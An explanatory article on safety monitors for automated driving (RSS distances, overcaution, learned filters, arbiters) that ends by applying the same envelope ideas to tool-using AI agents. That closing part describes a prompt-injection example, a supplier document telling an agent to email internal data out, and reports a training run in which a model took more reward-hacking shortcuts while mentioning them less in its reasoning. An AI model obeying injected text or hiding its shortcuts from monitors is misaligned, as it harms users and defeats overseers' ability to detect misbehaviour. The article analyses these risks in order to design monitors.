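The simplest measure of overcaution is the share of time the monitor overrides the learned policy. It is easy to log, but it depends on the policy as much as on the envelope. *SEIDM* (2026) examines the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car. Even when the time to collision is above 10 seconds, the formula typically produces accelerations below 0.25 m/s², which leaves needlessly large gaps. A monitor around a policy this cautious would rarely intervene, however restrictive its rules. To measure how much the envelope itself reduces performance, an engineer has to run the same policy with and without it.

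A second measure is the size of the monitor's changes, such as the difference between the proposed and the applied acceleration. A monitor can intervene less often but make larger changes. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared monitors for cruise control in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*. One that intervened in 6.63% of steps made slightly larger changes on average than another that intervened in 8.11%. Its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was also 23% higher at the 95th percentile, so passengers would probably have found the ride rougher. Neither the frequency nor the size of interventions distinguishes needless ones from those that prevented a crash.

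Trip time measures the passenger's delay but not the delay to everyone else. If a car waits 5 seconds longer to merge and ten cars are stuck behind it, the total delay is 55 seconds. Traffic flow, the number of vehicles passing a point each hour, includes those cars but can miss delay on a road that is not full, because every car that arrives still gets through, only more slowly. Average speed is therefore needed alongside flow.

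### Evidence from simulated and recorded traffic

The European Commission's JRC simulated RSS on a freeway in 2019. Ahn and Kim's *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* reports that RSS made adaptive cruise control safer in the simulation but could reduce traffic flow by keeping cars further apart than necessary. That result is unsurprising given the arithmetic above, but the size of the loss in flow depends on the parameter values and how full the road is.

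Ahn and Kim looked for evidence in real driving instead. They trained a neural network on the highD motorway recordings to predict each vehicle's speed, and extracted the relationships it had learned between neighbouring vehicles. A second program searched for a simple formula to describe them. With speeds in km/h and distance in metres, the result was

d = (v_r² + v_f + a_r + v_r) / (2v_f)

where a_r is the rear car's acceleration. On the recorded traffic, RSS asked for 10 to 30 metres more than the actual gaps, and the new formula for 0 to 10 metres more. Ahn and Kim conclude that RSS trades away a significant amount of traffic flow.

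When both cars travel at the same steady speed, the new formula reduces to half the speed plus one metre, so the neural network has more or less rediscovered the driving-school rule. The formula breaks down behind slow traffic. A car at 100 km/h would have to stay 505 metres behind one doing 10 km/h, and infinitely far behind a stationary one.

The comparison shows that RSS requires more space than drivers leave, but it doesn't show that the extra space is unnecessary. Ahn and Kim treat the recorded gaps as safe because the recordings contain no accidents, but a short gap causes a crash only if the car in front brakes hard. When Hassanin and colleagues replayed near-crashes from Shanghai, RSS made at least 80% of them less severe. However, Ahn and Kim chose values that shorten the distance RSS requires. They assumed the same maximum braking for both cars, 4.9 m/s², and report a safe distance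 of 61 metres at 100 km/h, whereas Intel's values would give 104 metres.

A later JRC study found that caution can improve traffic. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow*, examined the lane-change rule in UN Regulation 157. An automated car may move over only if the vehicle approaching in the next lane is further back than

s = 0.4(v_r − v) + (v_r − v)²/(2 × 3) + v × 1

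in metres, where v is the car's own speed and v_r that of the approaching vehicle, both in m/s. The terms allow for 0.4 seconds of reaction, braking at 3 m/s², and a gap of one second at the end. If the car is doing 100 km/h and the other vehicle 130, the rule requires 43 metres.

Human drivers often leave less space than the rule requires. Of 7,832 lane changes in the highD recordings, 43% were too tight. In dense traffic, the lanes where more than half of the lane changes were too tight also carried fewer vehicles, though it is unclear from the recordings whether tight lane changes caused the congestion or the reverse.

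The researchers therefore simulated the most congested recording, a 434-metre stretch, 30 times at each of six compliance levels, from 0 to 100% of vehicles obeying the rule. Flow rose only slightly, because it could not exceed the rate at which vehicles arrived. Average speed rose sharply, even when only 20% of vehicles obeyed, and the number of lane changes stayed about the same. This is probably because a tight lane change makes the driver behind brake, and the disturbance travels back through the traffic. With fewer disturbances, larger gaps appeared and lane changes became easier.

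This is good evidence that a moderate rule for changing lanes need not slow traffic, but it is weak evidence about RSS. The simulation covered only optional lane changes, so no vehicle had to change lanes to reach an exit. The regulation is also far less demanding than RSS. When both vehicles travel at 100 km/h, it requires 28 metres behind the car, whereas RSS with Intel's values requires about 166. All the simulated cars also kept the same following distance, which is where RSS reduces road capacity most. *Simulating deployment of connectivity and automation on the Antwerp ring road*, another JRC simulation study, by Mattas, Makridis and colleagues, found that automated cars can worsen traffic flow, depending on demand. Cars that also exchanged data by radio could improve it if there were enough of them.

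### Mobileye's case that safety need not cost throughput

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua addressed the question in *Vision Zero* (2018), a year before the JRC simulated RSS. They wanted to apply RSS to cars with human drivers, and compared it with two existing ways of preventing deaths. Slowing traffic from 50 to 30 km/h saves lives but makes journeys about two-thirds longer. Automatic emergency braking does not hold up traffic, but it brakes only when the time to collision falls to 1 to 2 seconds. If two cars are travelling at nearly the same speed, that time is very long even when they are close together, so the system would tolerate a gap of a few centimetres at 36 km/h.

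Their alternative, automatic preventive braking, starts as soon as the distance becomes unsafe under RSS, but brakes gently. The deceleration increases at a fixed rate, which limits the jerk, until it reaches a_min,brake. The RSS proof still holds if the safe distance is recalculated for this gentler stop.

A car travelling at 20 m/s would stop in 50 metres if it immediately braked at 4 m/s². If its braking instead increased by 2 m/s² each second up to the same limit, it would need 69 metres. Gentler braking therefore has to start earlier, which lengthens the safe distance and reduces the lane's capacity.

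Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue, without simulating traffic or calculating capacity, that the system would preserve throughput because it intervenes only when a driver is careless. They expect most drivers to accept it as they accept electronic stability control, which prevents skids and usually goes unnoticed. But skids are rare, and the German insurers' videos showed that short gaps are common, so the system would brake for a large share of ordinary traffic. Their estimate that it would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes also comes from assumptions about the sensors, not from a trial.

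Emergency braking is so hard that a needless stop can cause a rear-end crash. Manufacturers therefore tune the system to brake only when a collision is almost certain, and it misses real dangers as a result. Gentle braking makes each false alarm less harmful, though not less frequent. Engineers can then accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses, and use the system at high speed.

### Counting a swerve as an escape

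Mobileye's fifth rule can require a car to swerve, but RSS calculates the following distance as if the car could only brake. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, 2020) works out how much closer cars could follow if they could also swerve into a free lane or onto the shoulder.

A swerve takes roughly the same time at any normal road speed, so the distance it uses grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. Above some speed, swerving therefore needs less distance than braking. For guaranteed braking of 2, 3 and 4 m/s², that speed is 8.1, 11.4 and 14.6 m/s (29, 41 and 53 km/h), respectively. At higher speeds, swerving reduces the required distance by up to 42%.

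The proof has to cover more cases than the original. Either car may brake or swerve, and the front car may swerve to reveal a third car braking ahead. The rear car therefore needs enough room to respond to the third car too, with a doubled response time because it reacts only after the front car has reacted. To check that the manoeuvres were realistic, De Iaco and colleagues compared their simplified car model with a more detailed one that included tyre forces. When both kept to comfortable accelerations, the swerve distances differed by 0.7 to 7.7%.

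The shorter distance costs a good deal in assumptions:

- The neighbouring lane has to be free, and to stay free until the car gets there. In dense traffic, where capacity matters most, it usually isn't.
- Unlike the original proof, the new one relies on the front car keeping its own distance from the third car, unless the rear car can measure the third car's position for itself.
- Cars never brake and swerve at once, and never return to a lane they have committed to leaving.
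- The swerve uses 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, ten times the limit in Intel's library. Raising that limit would make cars in neighbouring lanes count as too close.

The last assumption makes the method hard to combine with the rest of RSS. The worked example also uses a straight road and a response time of only 0.1 seconds. An envelope could use the shorter distance on an empty motorway with a clear shoulder, but the longer distance does little harm there.

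### Planning so that the monitor stays quiet

An easier remedy is to keep the rules and change how the car drives within them. Hasuo notes that proper responses can be harsh because their designers considered only safety, not comfort, progress or fuel. A planner that takes the monitor's limits into account can ease off the accelerator early and avoid most of these harsh responses. It can also use a map, and *Vision Zero* proposes one that shows where lanes merge and where pedestrians may be hidden, so that the car can adjust its speed slightly in advance.

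This doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, since the monitor still checks every command and overrules the planner if its forecast is wrong. But it makes overcaution harder to measure. The monitor will intervene less, but part of that improvement may only reflect a more cautious planner. If the car now stays 10 metres further back to avoid triggering the monitor, the intervention rate falls, but the lane carries fewer cars. The planner also can't recover the lane capacity lost to the safe distance the monitor requires.

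Handing control back promptly after a harsh response begins limits the loss. Goal-aware variants of RSS, such as the Event-B model by Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, also require the response to achieve a goal, such as reaching a chosen stopping place. These variants need more assumptions because reaching a place depends on more of the surrounding traffic than stopping does. The Event-B model, for example, assumes that other cars travel at constant speeds.

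Hasuo also suggests rules that take account of what drivers know about each other. If a car has been signalling, the driver behind can be expected to react sooner, so the rule could allow a smaller gap. UN Regulation 157 already does this by applying its 0.4-second reaction time only if the car's indicator has been on for long enough. Such a rule would help cars that are blocked from merging, but its safety guarantee would depend on the other driver noticing the signal.

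### Margins that change during the drive

A fixed margin has to suit the worst conditions, so it is larger than necessary in good ones. Micro-ODDs deal with this by switching between distances that engineers have proved separately. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 instead let the margin vary continuously.

Zhou and colleagues tested twelve cruise-control policies, most of them learned from recorded data, without changing the policies themselves. The monitor predicts the state of the road a tenth of a second ahead and checks that the gap to the car in front will be at least 3 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.5 seconds. It adds a margin based on its recent prediction errors, so the margin grows when a heavier load or a steep hill makes the predictions less accurate. The margin never falls below a minimum that Zhou and colleagues calibrated beforehand from 500 prediction errors.

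Each monitor went through 2,400 simulated runs with changes in the slope and in the car's mass, brake strength and engine strength. A run counted as safe if the gap never fell below the required distance.

| Monitor | Safe runs | Average change to the command (scale −1 to 1) | Jerk, 95th percentile (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model of the car | 74.4% | 0.0177 | 2.64 |
| Eight models, margin fixed by calibration | 88.9% | 0.0172 | 3.13 |
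| Adaptive margin and choice of models | 94.3% | 0.0183 | 3.24 |
| Larger fixed margin | 95.3% | 0.0188 | 3.36 |
| Eight models, all checked every time | 99.0% | 0.0179 | 3.03 |

The adaptive monitor beat the one in the first row by almost 20 percentage points while intervening less often. But the monitor in the last row, which always allowed for all eight models, was safer still, with smaller changes and less jerk. Compared with that monitor, the adaptive one saved computing time, about 21% in a separate test. In a further trial, a well-chosen fixed margin did at least as well as the adaptive monitor, with 162 safe runs out of 180 against 158. Zhou and colleagues accept that their results do not establish a general advantage for adapting during the drive. None of the monitors allowed a collision, so the percentages measure lost distance, not crashes.

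The guarantee is also much weaker than an RSS-style proof. For a single step, the prediction error has at least a 90% chance of staying within the calibrated bound, if conditions resemble those during calibration. Over 500 steps, that would allow 50 exceptions on average. Turning the bound into a safe gap requires a margin 1.8 times the adaptive monitor's initial margin, and the guarantee no longer holds once updates are made while driving.

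### Should a policy's confidence relax the rule?

Borquez and Fisac (2026) adjust the monitor to the learned policy instead of the road in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*. Their monitor tracks the car's clearance from the track boundary, measured along the best of three emergency stops, and lets it shrink by at most a fraction γ in each step. If the clearance is one metre, the next step must leave at least 92 centimetres when γ is 0.08, and at least 45 centimetres when γ is 0.55. The clearance never reaches zero under either setting, provided the monitor's model of the car is correct, but the lower setting makes the car approach the boundary more slowly.

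A second network sets γ. It learned to compress and reconstruct the laser scans used to train the driving policy, and it reconstructs unfamiliar scans poorly. A large reconstruction error therefore counts as low confidence and makes the monitor stricter.

The tests simulated one-tenth-scale racing cars. The policy was trained on gentle left-hand corners, then tested on three tracks with sharp corners, including some right-hand ones. The tests ran each method for 60 laps at the tyre friction the monitor assumed (1.05), and for another 60 at much lower friction (0.6) without updating the monitor.

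| Monitor | Laps completed, expected friction | Lap time | Laps completed, low friction | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 23.6 s | 0 | – |
| Strict (γ = 0.08) | 60 | 31.4 s | 60 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive (γ = 0.55) | 60 | 30.4 s | 48 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 60 | 30.2 s | 60 | 30.8 s |

The confidence-based monitor was as fast as the permissive one and as safe as the strict one. At the expected friction, it saved 1.2 seconds a lap over the strict monitor, about 4%, so the strict setting slowed the car only slightly. On the slippery track, the car crashed in ten laps and timed out in two with the permissive monitor, and even the laps it finished were slower than with the strict one.

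Using confidence in this way is harmless while the monitor's assumptions hold, because every setting the monitor can choose is safe and a wrong estimate only wastes time. If the assumptions fail, safety depends on confidence dropping in the right places, and in this experiment it did so partly by luck. The second network cannot observe friction, as Borquez and Fisac acknowledge. Its confidence fell at sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and those corners happened to be where the lack of grip mattered. If a familiar bend were icy, confidence would stay high and the monitor would stay permissive even though its model was wrong there.

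Relaxing the rules when a learned system is confident is also risky because the system can be confident and wrong, as in the Zoox crash in Las Vegas. Borquez and Fisac use a separate network instead of the policy's own confidence rating, but that network was trained on the same scenes as the policy. If the policy learned to drive badly in one of those scenes, the network will still rate the scene as familiar.

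A designer can ask whether the envelope's most permissive setting would be acceptable if it applied all the time. If so, the learned component's confidence can only add caution, and using it risks little. Otherwise, the envelope's safety depends on the component it was supposed to guard against. The RSS following distance cannot be safely relaxed, because Strauss and Mitsch proved that any shorter distance allows a collision under RSS's assumptions. Low confidence could still be a reason to keep a longer distance, since a false alarm would then waste only some time and road space.

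## Fitting the envelope around a learned driving policy

Borquez and Fisac put their monitor between a finished policy and the car's controls. Designers can also apply rules earlier, while the policy is learning or when the car is choosing between possible paths. The placement affects what the policy can learn to depend on and how much time remains to correct a mistake.

### Where the check acts

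During training, the rules can be part of the score. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, describes how reinforcement learning at General Motors can reward progress and penalise collisions and boundary violations. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a model called the Critic grades simulated driving. Penalties make bad driving rarer, but they don't guarantee safe driving on the road, because they don't check individual commands. If a rule is wrong, the policy learns the error. For example, if the penalty ignores how far cyclists wobble, the policy learns that it can pass one with 20 centimetres to spare without being penalised. A slow check does little harm at this stage, since the simulation can be paused until the check finishes.

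A shield that corrects actions during training can make the policy depend on it. If the shield replaces an unsafe command and the policy receives the reward for the safe one, training does not discourage the policy from proposing unsafe commands. The policy will then drive badly if engineers later remove the shield or change its settings. Penalising the policy for each correction prevents this dependence.

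General Motors uses rules in training and again as guardrails on the policy's final trajectory, the planned path and speed for the next few seconds. A policy trained on the rules will seldom trigger them, but training also rewards behaviour that a rule wrongly accepts. If both stages use the same rule, the policy's remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that the guardrail also misses. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one of the car's checks out of training.

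Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, tested a check on the trajectories proposed by a network trained on 300 hours of human driving. They also used the network to drive a real car in downtown San Francisco. The check rejects a trajectory that exceeds the car's physical limits, breaks a traffic rule or comes too close to the predicted position of another road user. The system then generates simple alternatives that follow the lane, such as holding a speed or making an emergency stop, and picks the acceptable one closest to the network's proposal.

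In simulation, the check reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Ordinary driving improved too, with uncomfortable braking falling from 313 events to 24. But the car fell well behind the recorded human driver 29.5% more often. One collision every 217 miles is still far worse than human drivers do, although the simulation counted any gap under 5 centimetres as a collision.

This policy learned by imitating people, with no check running, so it could not learn to rely on one. The check itself depends on predictions of where other road users will go. If a prediction is confidently wrong, as in the Zoox crash in Las Vegas, the check can approve a dangerous trajectory. A late result from the check is less serious, provided that every approved trajectory ends in a safe stop, because the car can keep following the last approved one.

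A check just before the brakes and steering also catches errors in the software that turns trajectories into commands, but it has the least time to act and can do little except limit the command or brake. The response time used to calculate the safe distance has to include the check's delay. If the check doesn't finish in time, the system should apply the fallback, because letting the command through would void the guarantee. Developers can also come to depend on this check without noticing. A retrained policy may drive worse while the crash record stays the same because the check compensates, so engineers need to track its interventions.

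Some final checks need no information about the traffic. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system that limits how sharply it can steer. The limit prevents swerves too sudden for a driver to correct, and the driver corrects gentler errors. This works at Level 2, where a person supervises constantly. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, the subject of the paper, lets the driver look away in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The system must then detect the gentler errors, which requires reliable perception.

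### How Nvidia's car chooses between two systems

Nvidia's DRIVE AV software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA is a Level 2 system. Nvidia says the software uses an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data into a planned trajectory, for core driving, and runs a "parallel classical safety stack" alongside it. A classical stack is a full set of driving software with separate modules for tasks such as detecting objects and planning a path. When Nvidia launched its Halos safety system in 2025, Marco Pavone, who leads its research on autonomous vehicles, justified extra safeguards by saying that end-to-end development rules out the traditional method of designing and verifying a system part by part.

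With two stacks, the car needs an arbiter to decide which one to follow. Nvidia's staff have described its job in three ways. In a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" lets the network drive when it is confident that the network can handle the situation safely, and otherwise returns control to the classical stack. Ali Kani, Nvidia's head of automotive, told the journalist Ksenia Se during a test ride in San Francisco that the network might see a gap and start to turn right on red where this is illegal, and the classical stack would block the turn. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a weaker source, attributes a third version to Sarah Tariq, another Nvidia executive, in which the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the network's.

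These methods can give different results when the network is confident about an illegal turn.

| Description | How the arbiter works | Result for a confident but illegal turn |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Switches stacks when confidence is low | The turn goes ahead unless something else checks the rule |
| Kani | The classical stack blocks individual actions | The car does not turn |
| Tariq, as reported | Compares both paths for safety and comfort | It depends on how much weight legality gets |

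The car may combine all three. Nvidia's public descriptions do not explain how the evaluator measures confidence, what threshold it uses or which stack prevails if the methods disagree. They also omit how often the classical stack takes over and how long the switch takes. An envelope in the strict sense has conditions that apply however confident the network is, as Kani's version would. From these descriptions, outsiders cannot tell whether the CLA has such an envelope or switches stacks on confidence alone.

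Switching also leaves the classical stack to handle the hardest situations, since confidence should be lowest in unusual ones. Huang called this stack "simpler", but also said it took six or seven years to build. The Simplex architecture relies on a backup controller simple enough to trust, but a complete driving stack has much more to verify.

For now, the driver is the final safeguard. During Se's ride, the car sometimes hesitated or braked needlessly, and Kani warned that the driver might have to take over in dense traffic. The same arbiter in a driverless car would need much stronger evidence behind it, because nobody would be there to correct a bad choice.

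### Mobileye, Waymo and the developers who trust the network most

Mobileye has published a more exact rule for combining systems, which *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback. A primary system makes a prediction, such as where the lane is, and a guardian judges whether it is valid. If the guardian accepts the prediction, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the prediction of a separate fallback system.

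They state that if each system fails with probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability on the order of ε². The reason is that two things must go wrong together:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

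Each case has a probability of at most ε², so the total is at most 3ε². If each system fails once in 1,000 hours, the bound is 3 failures per million hours. Three systems that each draw a slightly different lane have no majority, so the rule extends majority voting to questions with more than two answers. Unlike Huang's account of the evaluator, the rule specifies what happens after each judgement, but engineers still have to build a guardian that can recognise a wrong lane.

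In Mobileye's design, RSS instead separates correct driving from incorrect driving. This division matches the two requirements that *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets out. The system must fail no more often than human drivers, and it must eliminate unreasonable risk, with the company open about where it draws the line. Mobileye (2026) reports that in March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the company's safety management system for Level 4, meaning cars that need no driver within their ODD. That recommendation concerns how the company manages safety and does not certify that the guardian works.

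Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer in its driverless cars that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, as a "hard backstop". Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The limits may be explicit while learned components judge whether a trajectory breaks them. Waymo has not published the rules or a proof, so its road record is better evidence for the whole car than for this layer.

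Other developers rely more heavily on the network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Agarwal favours a more structured design, but says that such a network can learn from large amounts of unlabelled driving and avoids the information loss that comes from first reducing the scene to a list of objects. Developers can still add a check on the network's output, as Nvidia does.

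Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. His claim is some evidence because Waymo has tried these systems, but he gave no figures. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz object that a network trained to imitate people is more likely to learn "common & incorrect" behaviour than "rare & correct" behaviour. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so the network learns to do the same. This is a good argument against plain imitation, but it is weaker if the developer removes bad examples from the data, as Kani says Nvidia does, or adds penalties in training. Neither remedy guarantees a full stop at every sign, but a separate rule can if the car detects the sign.

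### When the policy and the monitor miss the same pedestrian

Common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables several safeguards meant to back each other up. Suppose a perception network leaves a pedestrian in dark clothing off its list of detected objects. The policy uses that list to plan a path through the place where the pedestrian is standing. The monitor checks the path against the same list, finds nothing in the way and approves it. The car hits the pedestrian even though the policy and the monitor both worked correctly on the information they received and the proof behind the monitor is still valid.

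Several of these designs are open to this failure. SafetyNet's policy and check use output from the same perception system. General Motors' guardrails can use objects and maps decoded from an encoder that also feeds the trajectory planner. Waymo's validation layer is separate, but the component that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo does not say whether the layer also detects objects itself. In June 2026, NVIDIA listed perception among the functions of its rule-based layer for robotaxis, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers to "independent safety checks". NVIDIA does not specify in either description which sensors or trained networks the layer shares with the driving model.

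SafetyNet's 95% reduction in collisions does not account for the risk that perception misses a pedestrian. The simulator rebuilt each scene from recorded perception output, so a pedestrian the original car had missed was not in the simulation. The policy could drive through that spot without the test counting a collision.

Sensor voting, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose it, relies on sensors failing nearly independently. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, respectively. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters, after allowing for the small sample.

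If all three sensors also missed the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, the failure rate would rise tenfold, to about 11 in 100,000. Shared perception errors would likewise push the failure rate above Mobileye's 3ε² bound. If the primary and the guardian missed the same object once in 10,000 hours, that would add 100 failures per million hours to the original 3.

Several kinds of sensor do not provide independent safeguards if one network combines them. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate this with an artificial problem in which three sensors have independent errors, but the camera's signal is much harder to learn from. A single network trained on all three soon learns to use the radar and lidar, then stays at an error of about ε for a very long time. If ε is 1 in 1,000, that lasts about 1,000 times as long as learning the camera's signal alone. Separate networks with a majority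 vote easily reach an error on the order of ε². Real sensors are less tidy than this example, and Waymo told Axios that its models' perception was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together. But that does not show that the sensors fail independently, because perception can improve on average and still have shared failures.

In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye describes developing two completely separate self-driving systems, a design that *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* also proposes. Two systems cost more than one, and they can disagree. If the monitor brakes whenever either system detects an obstacle, the car reacts to the false alarms of both, but if it waits for them to agree, a miss by either system prevents braking.

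The computer can also be a common cause of failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends running the guards on a different computer system. It also warns of complex faults in the link between sensor and guard, such as a faulty component that sends different data to different recipients. RoboHorizon reports that both of Nvidia's stacks run on a single chip, whereas Huang spoke of two chips. Even with two chips, it matters whether the classical stack can still stop the car after the chip that runs the network fails.

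### Filters that learn what counts as danger

An explicit rule needs quantities the car can measure, such as a gap or a speed. Some dangers are hard to express that way, such as a bag about to spill or a stack of objects about to topple. A safety filter, meaning a monitor that corrects actions, can learn to recognise these dangers from images.

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, built a filter that lets the user define the danger with a picture. It relies on a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a set of numbers *z* and predicts how an action will change them. A second network compares *z* with the numbers for the user's picture and gives a margin ℓ(*z*), which is low when the two scenes are alike in the ways that matter for safety. The filter then learns a value *V*, the lowest margin that the robot will ever reach if it does its best to stay away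 from the danger:

*V*(*z*) = min(ℓ(*z*), max over actions *a* of *V*(*z*′))

where *z*′ is the predicted state after action *a*. Training uses a version that gives distant events less weight. If a proposed action would keep *V* above a threshold δ, the filter allows it. Otherwise, a learned safety policy takes over. If the predictions and *V* were exact, "*V* is above δ" would be an invariant, just like "the car can still brake in time" in RSS.

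Agrawal and colleagues set δ using conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a threshold from labelled examples. In their simulated driving test, a car moved at a constant speed and could only steer. The calibration examples were pairs of images taken from positions within half a metre of each other. They chose δ so that at least 99.5% of new pairs of this kind would be classed as similar, provided that the new pairs resembled the calibration pairs.

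The team then started the car from 250 positions where a perfect controller could have avoided the danger zone.

| Filter | Starts from which the car stayed safe |
|---|---|
| Given the true position, danger zone can change | 98.8% |
| Learned from images, danger zone can change (AnySafe) | 92.4% |
| Learned from images, one fixed danger zone | 90.8% |
| AnySafe without the network that picks out safety features | 83.6% |

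AnySafe did about as well as a filter trained for a single danger zone, which is impressive given how much more flexible it is. But the car still entered the danger zone from 19 of the 250 positions, or 7.6%. This is consistent with the 99.5% figure, because the statistical guarantee covers only whether the margin recognises similar images, not errors in *V* or mistakes by the safety policy. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that errors in *V* are small.

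AnySafe was also tested on a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table while avoiding a region shown in a picture. It had a higher success rate than a set of three fixed filters, and it recognised a forbidden region between two of those filters' regions that none of the three detected. However, the method works only with the kinds of image in the world model's training data, so a driver could not show it a picture of a new kind of hazard and rely on the result.

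When a filter learns the definition of danger, its guarantee becomes much weaker. An engineer can list and check the assumptions behind the RSS guarantee. AnySafe's guarantee holds on average over examples like the calibration data, and it covers how well the filter recognizes danger, not whether the car avoids it. Even a perfect *V* would protect only against what the margin treats as dangerous. If the margin omits wheelchairs, the filter will not account for them, and no calculation based on that margin will reveal the mistake.

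Learned filters are useful for dangers that nobody can yet write down, and flood water like that in Waymo's recall may be one. A designer can add a learned filter without weakening the explicit rules if it can only reject actions. When it rejects an action, the car should use the fallback that engineers have already proved safe. If the filter misses a danger, the car is no worse off than it would be without the filter, although false alarms will make it stop more often. In AnySafe, a learned policy also takes control after a rejection. In a car, that policy could steer away from the pictured danger and hit a cyclist, so the explicit monitor would have to check its commands too.

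## Writing enforceable rules for AI agents that use tools

A car's monitor checks steering and acceleration, but an AI agent acts by writing text. The agent's learned policy is a large language model, a network trained to continue text. A host program connects the model to tools such as an email account, a payment service or a file system. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments, for example the payment service with an amount of 100 dollars and a recipient's account. The host program runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which writes its next call.

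No money moves until the host program runs the call, so a monitor can first check the call against the agent's rules. Like the monitor in a car, it can do this without any analysis of the network's internals, and it keeps working if a developer replaces the model with a newer one.

Agents need such a check partly because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. A supplier's document might contain a sentence telling the agent to email internal data to an outside address. The model receives the document and the user's request as the same kind of text, so it may obey either.

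### Judging calls instead of explanations

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor could read it. If the reasoning mentions deceiving the user, refusing the next tool call is sensible. It is much riskier to accept a reassuring explanation as grounds for allowing a call that the rules would otherwise refuse, because training can change what a model writes about its actions without improving the actions.

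Google saw this in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts, which means earning a high score in training without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words about shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common.

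If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end, which looks like progress even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, but a similar run supports the explanation. In that run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Even after the penalty, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so the reasoning is worth reading as an extra warning. A designer can safely use it to refuse more actions, like a learned filter in a car, but should never use it as grounds for permitting one.

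### The driving envelope, part by part

Each part of the driving envelope has a counterpart in an agent.

| Part | In a car | In an agent that uses tools |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds | Balances, permissions, running jobs, earlier calls, where data came from |
| Action | Steering and acceleration | One tool call with its arguments |
| Delay | Response time ρ | Time until a stop order takes effect, and calls already on their way |
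| Reasonable worst case | Hardest braking by the car in front | Highest price, slowest shutdown, most hostile text in a document |
| Fallback | Braking to a stop | Refusing the call, asking a person, or shutting down what is running |

Some of the state is easier for an agent's monitor to check than for a car's. A bank's database holds the exact balance, while a car can only estimate the gap ahead. But the car's designers can use physics to calculate how far it will travel while braking. There is no equivalent law for predicting what a refund or a script will do, so someone has to write down the effects of every tool.

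Refusing a tool call is also a less dependable fallback. It usually leaves things as they are, which is harmless if nothing is in progress. But if the agent has already charged a customer for a flight, refusing the booking call leaves the customer without the money or the ticket. And if the agent has started a process that keeps running, refusing further calls does not stop it.

### A budget with a stopping distance

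Suppose an agent rents computers to run jobs and is allowed to spend up to 1,000 dollars. Each running job costs 40 dollars an hour, and stopping jobs may take 3 hours. A rule that stops jobs only once spending reaches 1,000 dollars would not enforce the limit, because four jobs running at that point could cost another 480 dollars before they stopped.

The budget needs the equivalent of a braking distance. After a stop order, a job can cost at most 3 × 40 = 120 dollars, so while jobs are running the monitor maintains this invariant:

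money spent + 120 × number of running jobs ≤ 1,000

Say the agent has spent 500 and has three jobs running. If it asks for a fourth, the total is 500 + 480 = 980, and the monitor allows it. A fifth would bring the total to 500 + 600 = 1,100, so the monitor refuses it, although the agent has spent only half its budget of 1,000.

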